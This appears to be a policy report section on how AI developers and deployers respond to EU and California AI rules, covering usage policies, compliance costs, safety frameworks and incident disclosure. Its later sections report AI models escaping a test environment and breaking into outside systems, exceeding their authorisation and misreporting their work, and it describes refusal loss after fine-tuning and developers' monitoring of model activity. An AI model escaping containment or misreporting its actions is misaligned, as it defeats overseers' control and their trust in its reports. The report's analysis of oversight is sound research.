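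The damage that fine-tuning does to a model's refusals may be repairable. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that models that process sound can still detect a harmful request after fine-tuning but become less likely to refuse it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training data disrupts the mechanism that turns safety training into a refusal, and that this explains why a model's alignment is both fragile and recoverable. If so, a builder may not need to repeat the developer's safety training, but it does need to find out that the model has become less likely to refuse.

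Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a model on CVs that experts have scored. This uses far less than a third of the original training compute, so the firm takes on no model duties. Its tests will probably measure how well the tool reads CVs, which may improve even as the tool gets worse at refusing. From December 2027, the high-risk rules should give the firm reason to check for discriminatory requests. Those rules won't apply to a firm that fine-tunes a model for a cooking app.

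A firm could do this check with little effort by running a few hundred harmful requests through the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the results. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer is better placed to do the check, because it can use the same tests for every customer and refuse to host a version that fails. The EU's code gives developers of the most capable models a reason to do so, but only for systemic risks.

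### Models with public weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. It can't filter requests on someone else's computer, test every modified copy or recall a version that has lost its refusals. Refusal training still protects people who use the model as released, but it does little against someone determined to remove it.

The developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that researchers don't yet know how well such methods work and that people can add the missing knowledge later. For a model with a serious systemic risk, the safest option in the EU's code may be to delay publishing the weights and give access only to vetted customers.

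Public weights also complicate the ban on non-consensual intimate images. The European Union says corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider releases its system, and gives open-source releases as an example. The ban excludes outcomes that require "significant technical modification", but it isn't clear whether light fine-tuning counts. A developer that publishes only the weights could also argue that it has supplied a model and not a system.

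*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the EU rules to cover the misuse of such models. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. A company that builds a nudifier app on a public model is the provider, and the ban clearly applies to it. Someone who modifies the model at home for personal use isn't a deployer under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional activity. Any penalty for that person would have to come from other laws, such as criminal law.

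## How have companies responded to use-based rules?

Model developers have responded to use-based rules mainly through their contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers use their models in hiring, lending, medicine and law only if a person reviews or supervises the results. Meeting this condition can be expensive for an employer, while the developer spends almost nothing. Companies also lobbied for a delay to the EU's high-risk rules, and got one in July 2026. Much less evidence exists about what application builders and deployers do. The best of it comes from New York City, where few employers have published a bias audit.

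### The reward for ruling out sensitive uses

Under Article 25 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the original provider of a general-purpose system does not have to help a company that makes the system high-risk if the provider has clearly prohibited that change.

Suppose 1,000 customers turn a developer's general assistant into hiring, lending or medical products, and answering each one's technical questions takes an engineer two days a year. That is 2,000 days of work, or about nine full-time engineers. The developer could avoid all of this work by excluding such uses in one sentence of its contract. It would lose the customers who comply, so the exclusion makes most sense where sensitive uses bring in little money. A builder that ignores the exclusion still becomes the provider, but has no right to the original provider's help under this rule.

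An exclusion can also keep the developer's own product out of the high-risk category, but under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this works only if the provider's advertising doesn't promote the excluded uses. DLA Piper notes, however, that many developers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment and legal research.

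It isn't settled what a developer must do for an exclusion to count. CERRE asks where the exclusion should appear and whether the developer must support it with technical safeguards. A developer could, for example, train its assistant to decline to rank job applicants. But a developer that sells online access to many customers may have little idea what most of them are building.

### Whether the supplier's duty survives an exclusion

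The exception is in Article 25(2), which applies when someone else repurposes a finished system. Article 25(4) covers suppliers of parts, including models, and requires a written agreement with the builder on information, access and assistance. Article 25(4) matters more for the CV-screening tool, because the software firm rents a model and builds the system itself.

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses, so on the wording alone, the duty still applies to them. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for CERRE, reads the duty as mandatory, so the supplier and its customer can't agree to waive it once it applies. But he argues that a clear exclusion should count as evidence that the supplier never agreed to supply a high-risk system, which would put the supplier outside the rule. The exclusion wouldn't help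 a supplier that had marketed its model for high-risk uses, or that knew about such a use and accepted it.

This exclusion seems a fair compromise. Without it, a software firm could break the developer's terms and then demand the developer's help. But a regulator would have to prove what the developer knew. The developer probably can't rely on the exclusion if a salesperson helped the firm set up its account, but probably can if the firm signed up online with a credit card.

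Many builders rent models through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr would apply the duty in Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. The builder would then ask the cloud company about the model's known faults, and the cloud company would ask the developer. Article 25(4) barely covers that second request, which would depend on what the cloud company and the developer had agreed.

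Schnurr also wants to limit what builders can ask for. Each request should relate to a specific legal obligation, and builders should be able to request more when the model has a greater effect on the product's risks. He warns that if suppliers find the duty uncertain or excessive, they may stop serving high-risk builders, including those in medicine.

The European Parliament wanted stronger cooperation duties. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported a provisional deal among parliamentary officials to extend these duties to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final amendment names AI models in Article 25(4) and allows fines. The amending law, which also postponed the high-risk rules, therefore gave developers more reason to write exclusions.

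### What the developers' terms allow

So far, the largest developers haven't used exclusions to keep their models out of hiring. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, credit, medicine and law. A builder whose tool gives tailored advice that requires a licence must also involve a licensed professional.

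Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. Its employment category covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", which includes the CV tool. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Someone must also tell the applicant that AI was involved. The same conditions apply to credit decisions, diagnoses and advice on a person's legal position.

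Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision", and lists employment, finance, healthcare and law among its examples. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids financial, legal and medical advice "without proper qualification". That clause concerns advice, so it wouldn't stop an employer from using Mistral's models to rank applicants. Meta's policy for Llama 4, whose weights it published in April 2025, prohibits unlawful discrimination in employment and credit and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law, but it doesn't require human review.

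| Developer | Hiring | Credit | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review; licensed professional for tailored advice |
| Anthropic | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure | Same as hiring | Same as hiring |
| Google | Harmful automated decisions need human supervision | Same as hiring | Same as hiring |
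| Meta (Llama 4) | Left to the customer, except for discrimination | Same as hiring | No unlicensed practice |
| Mistral AI | Outside the clause on professional advice | Clause covers financial advice, not lending decisions | Advice requires proper qualification |

Anthropic and OpenAI set stricter rules for policing. Anthropic bars customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, although it may tailor its restrictions for some government customers. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for law enforcement uses.

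Parts of these policies closely follow the AI Act. Like the Act, OpenAI's policy bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas also includes migration and "product safety components", a phrase that is easiest to understand if you know the Act. European rules on particular uses have probably influenced contracts for customers worldwide.

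But human review doesn't take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category. A policy that permits use in hiring with human review doesn't seem to state clearly that the system must not become high-risk, so the developer would probably still have to cooperate under Article 25(2). Under the draft guidelines, its general assistant might also count as high-risk. The developers may change their terms once the Commission publishes its final guidelines.

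OpenAI also bans evaluating individuals based on "personal traits", including by profiling. The software firm's tool can presumably still rank applicants by their qualifications, since the policy allows reviewed employment decisions, but it might not be allowed to score them for "team spirit". Anthropic's review requirement exempts summaries that aren't themselves the final recommendation, so the firm could avoid it by removing the scores and keeping the summaries. This wouldn't necessarily change the tool's status under the AI Act.

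### How the conditions move down the chain

Anthropic has changed the scope of its requirements for high-risk uses. *Updating our usage policy* introduced special requirements for uses affecting healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In August 2025, *Usage policy update* limited them to consumer-facing outputs, excluding dealings between businesses. A tool that shows its scores only to recruiters probably fell outside the requirements. The current version covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation, and took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies.

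Builders have to pass such conditions on. Anthropic's (2024) terms for using its models through Google's cloud required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own customers followed the usage policy. Anthropic's customers also had to decide whether the model's output suited their purpose and where it needed human review. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, has hosted an older Anthropic policy on its website. That policy required a qualified professional to review any legal, medical or financial advice before it reached a consumer, and it held the business responsible for the advice's accuracy.

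The 2024 terms also required customers to answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how they used the model. Under Article 25, by contrast, the builder needs information from the developer.

Enforcement is difficult because a developer can't easily observe whether customers do what it requires. It may be able to tell from its traffic that a customer is sending thousands of CVs, but not whether a recruiter reads the results. OpenAI and Anthropic can both cut off a customer that breaks their rules, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't.

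Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that a developer will leave safety work to the builder when the law regulates only the builder. These contracts fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because a developer could write strict terms and still spend heavily on making its AI model reliable.

### What developers offer instead

Besides providing the documentation that EU law already requires, developers vary their safeguards for some customers. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and can adjust certain blocks for approved customers. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for specific uses. These programmes help builders whose legitimate requests the model keeps refusing, but they don't help a builder fix errors such as a tool that misreads CVs.

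Google publishes a separate family of models for developers of health products. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* restricts automated decisions in healthcare and employment and, unlike Google's general policy, makes no exception for decisions made under human supervision. It lists this restriction under content intended to mislead, so it's hard to know how widely the restriction applies. Mistral AI has separate terms headed "AI Laws Responsibilities", which also apply to customers that run its models on their own computers.

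Meta's Llama 4 terms give no licence to companies based mainly in the EU, though people there can use products that other companies build on the model. A software firm in Dublin therefore can't build its CV tool on Llama 4, but a firm in Boston can build one and sell it to Irish employers. When Meta began withholding such models from the EU in 2024, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main dispute with regulators was over using personal data for training. So the AI Act's high-risk rules probably aren't the main reason for the restriction.

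Developers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs and damages. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers some protection against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. This protection doesn't cover a discrimination suit by a rejected job applicant. The distinction makes commercial sense because the developer chose the training data and can estimate the copyright risk across all its customers, while the discrimination risk depends on what each employer does. But the software firm and the employer are left to pay for a fault that may have come from the model.

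Schnurr suggests three ways for a supplier to give builders more information. It could publish general information, share sensitive details such as test results under a confidentiality agreement, and let a regulator or trusted third party check anything too sensitive to hand over. The third method would suit a security flaw that the supplier doesn't want to reveal to many customers. The second would be the most useful to the software firm, which needs test results to choose a model. However, Schnurr expects suppliers to guard these results because competitors would like to see them.

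### What builders and deployers do

The EU's high-risk rules have not yet applied, so nobody can measure compliance with them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has been in force since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool.

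That is an audit rate of under 5%, but the other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some had no automated hiring tool. Others could decide that theirs was out of scope, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The fines start at $500, which is probably less than an audit costs.

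New York's law and the EU's both let a company make the first judgment about whether the law applies to it, and New York's experience suggests that many companies will conclude that it doesn't. New York's law is a poor guide to the EU's in one respect, because it regulates only the employer, not the builder.

Honest companies may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business against drafts of the AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The final Act differs from those drafts, and the Commission has since written its guidelines, so the share of unclear cases should be smaller now.

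### The campaign for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay both the AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties on general-purpose models by two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules and said companies needed time to comply without falling behind foreign competitors. Most of the companies build AI into products or use it in their own work, though Mistral develops models.

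The Commission at first ruled out a pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president whose 2024 competitiveness report had shaped EU policy, called for pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. In November the Commission proposed postponing that stage. The duties on model developers had already taken effect in August as planned, so the proposed delay applied only to the use-based rules.

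More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider package of digital changes, which they called the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They worried that delaying the AI rules would expose people for longer to faulty or biased systems in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing. Systems already on the market when the rules begin can stay there under the old conditions, so a later start also exempts more of them.

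Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* took a position between the two, arguing that simplification should mean clearer responsibilities and procedures, not deregulation. A delay makes responsibilities clearer only if someone uses the time to explain them.

The companies had a good argument about timing. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out more than three months late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* gave 23 June as the deadline for comments, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page later gave 23 July, ten days before the rules were originally due to start. A small software firm couldn't have waited for the final guidance and still met the original start date, though large companies with their own compliance lawyers would have had an easier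 time.

### Whether the delay removed a working incentive

The delay seems to have changed little for model developers. OpenAI announced its clarified requirements for high-stakes uses in October 2026, three months after the delay became law, and Anthropic widened its own the following month. Both companies have other reasons to make these changes, such as American lawsuits and their reputations. Changing a usage policy also costs little, so these changes give little indication of whether the companies would have spent more on testing if the rules had started on time.

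The effect on builders is probably larger. Suppose two firms sell CV-screening tools, and one spent €50,000 in early 2026 preparing for the August deadline. The other waited and can now put off that spending for another 16 months. It can charge less in the meantime and hope for another postponement. The first firm may still benefit if its tests uncovered faults that would have driven customers away, but it has learned that preparing early is risky.

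Without a delay, some of that early spending would have been wasted, because a firm that designed its tests before the technical standards existed might have had to repeat them. The delay therefore removed a real but poorly targeted incentive to spend early. The EU also postponed duties that didn't depend on the standards, such as the employer's duty to tell applicants about the tool and the developer's duty to disclose known failures. A narrower postponement could have kept those duties on schedule.

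### Where the cost of the CV tool ends up

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The software firm would therefore pay €9,000–14,500 in total. If it has 100 employers as customers and passes on the whole cost, each pays €90–145.

A firm without a quality management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000–330,000. With the other costs, this comes to roughly €2,000–3,400 per employer, which a small firm would have to pay before selling anything.

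The proposal also estimated that human oversight would cost each deployer €5,000–8,000 a year. For 100 employers, that is €500,000–800,000 a year, more than the software firm's total even including a new quality system. These forecasts predate the final Act, and actual costs could be very different, but they suggest that most of the money will go on recruiters' time.

The developer's contract can increase that cost. On a strict reading of Anthropic's policy, a qualified person must review each of the 2,000 applications before the employer rejects anyone on the model's advice. At three minutes per application, that takes 100 hours, or €3,000 per vacancy if a recruiter costs €30 an hour. Reading only the top 20 takes one hour and costs €30. An employer that fills ten vacancies a year would save almost €30,000 by skipping the rest.

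The software firm could design the tool so that a recruiter must open a CV before rejecting it. But the employer chooses which tool to use, and a competitor's tool without that feature would look faster and cheaper to run. If the employer's recruiters reject CVs unopened, a good candidate ranked 1,400th because the tool garbled their CV loses out.

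## How have companies responded to capability-based rules?

Model developers have responded to capability-based rules mostly by writing legal versions of safety policies they already had. Most of the largest developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. In 2026 OpenAI slowed its training and cancelled a release over safety concerns, and Anthropic announced that it had crossed one of its own danger thresholds. The laws may have contributed to these decisions, but reputation and commercial interest could also explain them.

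### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that ties specific safeguards to specific model capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish their own frameworks, which no law required at the time.

| Company and version | What triggers action | What follows | Honesty | Refusals |
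|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; ability to sabotage important work; automation of AI research | Filters, access controls, security and public risk reports | Evidence that models don't tend to deceive | Limits on what the model will do |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | Not a main category | One possible safeguard |
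| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, undermining human control | Security measures and a reviewed safety argument before release | Monitoring for deceptive reasoning | One possible safeguard |
| Meta, February 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" | Not covered | One possible safeguard |
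| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Filters and refusal training | Lies in fewer than half of test cases | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have replaced their 2025 versions. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the July version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

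All five companies treat robustness mainly as protecting safeguards and model weights from attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires the filters that block weapons requests to be at least as robust as the first ones the company used. No framework in the table sets a maximum error rate for ordinary work such as reading CVs.

When companies address honesty, their concern is a model that deceives its overseers. xAI is unusual in setting a numerical limit, which is based on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The limit is easy to check but very lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

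### What companies changed as the laws arrived

Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing development if the company couldn't put the next level of safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

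Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay highly capable models. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Both promises depend on information about rivals that Anthropic admits it often won't have.

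The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in some cases it must give outside reviewers a nearly unredacted copy and let them publish their criticisms. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also loosened some commitments and added others. The company stopped treating persuasion as one of its main risk categories and said it may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for loosening them, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision introduced reports on how well safeguards work, in addition to reports on what models can do.

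The EU's code then brought persuasion back by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, lists it as one of four risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, compared with three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework two months after the code came out. The law seems to have widened the range of risks developers consider, but it hasn't yet led OpenAI to test thoroughly for manipulation before release.

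### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's governance framework is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it uses under the EU code. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards once a model reaches a given capability level. The company's governance framework also has levels, but it doesn't attach a fixed set of safeguards to each. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable levels". The difference matters because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break the framework it publishes under the law, and this promise would be much harder to enforce than a fixed set of safeguards.

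Companies have good reasons to keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary promises. The laws define catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, which doesn't match the companies' own definitions. A company would also make fewer voluntary promises if it risked a penalty for each one. But if only the compliance document is binding, the stricter promises remain voluntary. California could still argue that OpenAI's promises are binding, since the company writes that the two documents together describe its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to statements in either document.

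| Practice | Before the laws | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Voluntary | California requires it of large developers |
| Publish risk assessments with new models | Voluntary, in "system cards" | California requires it of large developers |
| Tell the government about risks from internal use | Voluntary | California requires it of large developers |
| Hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable | Voluntary; Anthropic promised to pause | Signatories of the EU code must do so, using their own criteria |
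| Publish regular risk reports across all models | Voluntary | Still voluntary; Anthropic does it |

The requirements in the second row created little new work for companies that already published system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. According to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer whose card contains the required information meets this part of SB 53. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That companies now do what the laws require is therefore poor evidence that the laws changed their conduct.

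Anthropic dropped its pause promise, but the rule in the fourth row still limits what it can do. Because it has signed the EU code, it can't go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable by its own criteria.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It objected to other parts of the code, especially those on copyright. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

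Meta declined to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act, according to the trade publication PPC Land. He also predicted that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

Kaplan has a point about scope, because the code contains much more specific commitments than the Act, such as giving outside evaluators access to models. Meta avoided those commitments by staying out of the code, but it still has to comply with the Act and has less certainty about what would satisfy the regulator. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and access.

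### What is known about compliance with SB 53

Large developers have published the documents that California requires, but it's much harder to tell whether they do what the documents describe. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is a guide to implementing SB 53 and not an audit of companies. It treats basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. (Two people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the California agency that receives the reports.)

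The law makes such an audit difficult. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A company that writes an ambiguous safety rule for itself can choose the less demanding reading when the rule becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated this coding model as "High" for cybersecurity. It replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already reflected this ambiguity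 by adding "probably" to its summary of which models needed safeguards against misbehaviour inside the company.

Serious incidents may also go unreported. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. When nobody is hurt, SB 53 covers an incident only if a model deceives its developer, so California may have had no right to a report on this one, even though it was among the year's best known. The EU's code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

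### The Commission's first questions

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. A Commission spokesperson said the questions included how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

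Anthropic had already disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The questions are an early step. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission uses all its enforcement powers if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

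The Commission's request probably didn't cause OpenAI's main changes, because OpenAI announced them in August and reports of the request came in November. OpenAI did know, however, that the Commission's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August. Being asked what it has changed still gives a company a reason to change something, even without a fine.

### OpenAI's slowdown and the cancelled release

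On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of models at that level, but AI Lab Watch had noted that the company hadn't yet specified them. OpenAI had to work out much of its response after the model existed.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also strengthened the barriers between its test environments and the internet, and began training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

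OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small programs now inspect the model's internal activity for every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

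This is strong evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct, but the cause is less clear. The company extended the monitoring to all Astra work involving tools after its decision on 7 August, which suggests that the threshold mattered. The Hugging Face breach also mattered, and OpenAI had restricted its research systems immediately afterwards. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the changes came as all the leading developers faced greater scrutiny.

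OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if OpenAI judges that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

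OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

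The law could have influenced this decision. OpenAI's governance framework, which SB 53 makes binding, bars OpenAI from releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk, and the EU code has a similar rule. But neither sets a minimum score for honesty, and OpenAI cited its own standards when explaining the decision. If it had released the model, it could probably have written a justification that regulators would have struggled to challenge.

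Reputation is a more convincing explanation. Another incident so soon after the Hugging Face breach would have been very damaging. A delay costs sales, but customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. An employer would be angry if its CV tool read 200 applications and reported reading all 2,000. OpenAI also had a replacement on the way, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

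Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. That criticism is fair, because a company with less to lose could have released a similar model. OpenAI itself seems to want firmer rules. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

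### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the expected harm from known problems with its models' values and behaviour is low, and that severe hidden problems across a model's behaviour are very unlikely. The report includes a review by Claude. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that it had understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

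METR also had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

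The finding bears on a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which the company crosses if it observes or expects AI research to double the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which makes

3 × 3 = 9

times as much effective compute. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if it grows 81-fold in one year.

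On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, five days after METR's assessment, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

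METR's work may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the same investor document that it might meet the threshold soon. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and American securities law punishes misleading statements to investors. SB 53 probably had less influence because its ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption would cover many underestimates of something this hard to measure.

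Anthropic also had less to lose by announcing that it had crossed the threshold than it would have under a policy with an automatic pause. The threshold calls for better security, monitoring of all critical AI development and other safeguards, but the company doesn't have to stop. Some investors may have welcomed the news that its research was accelerating.

Outside review exposed a weakness in a company's account of its own risks, which is what legislators hoped transparency would achieve. But California doesn't require such reviews, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

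### Do developers stay below the thresholds?

No published evidence shows that a developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid a law. The largest developers would gain little by doing so, since they already have models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and need more compute to compete. A smaller company has more reason to stay below the threshold if its next model would be its first above it.

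Researchers could look for an unusual cluster of models just below the line, much as economists look for taxpayers who report incomes just below a higher tax band. However, many developers don't publish their training compute. The Commission's guidelines also accept estimates with an error margin of 30%, according to PPC Land. A model that a developer reports at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could really have used as much as

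1.3 × 0.9 × 10^25 = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the threshold. A small cluster would therefore be hard to detect and harder to interpret.

A company can also avoid its own capability thresholds by rewriting them. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. This made the threshold harder to cross, but Anthropic announced four months later that it had crossed it, so the revision doesn't look like a successful attempt at avoidance.

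An older example is more worrying because it shows that a company that breaks its own rule can respond by relaxing it, as SB 53 still allows. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Its openness was admirable, and the new interval may have produced better tests.

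### Does everyday reliability lose out?

There is also no direct evidence that the laws' focus on catastrophes has led developers to neglect everyday reliability. Developers don't publish how much they spend on preventing weapons misuse or on making their models read documents correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether one kind of work has displaced the other.

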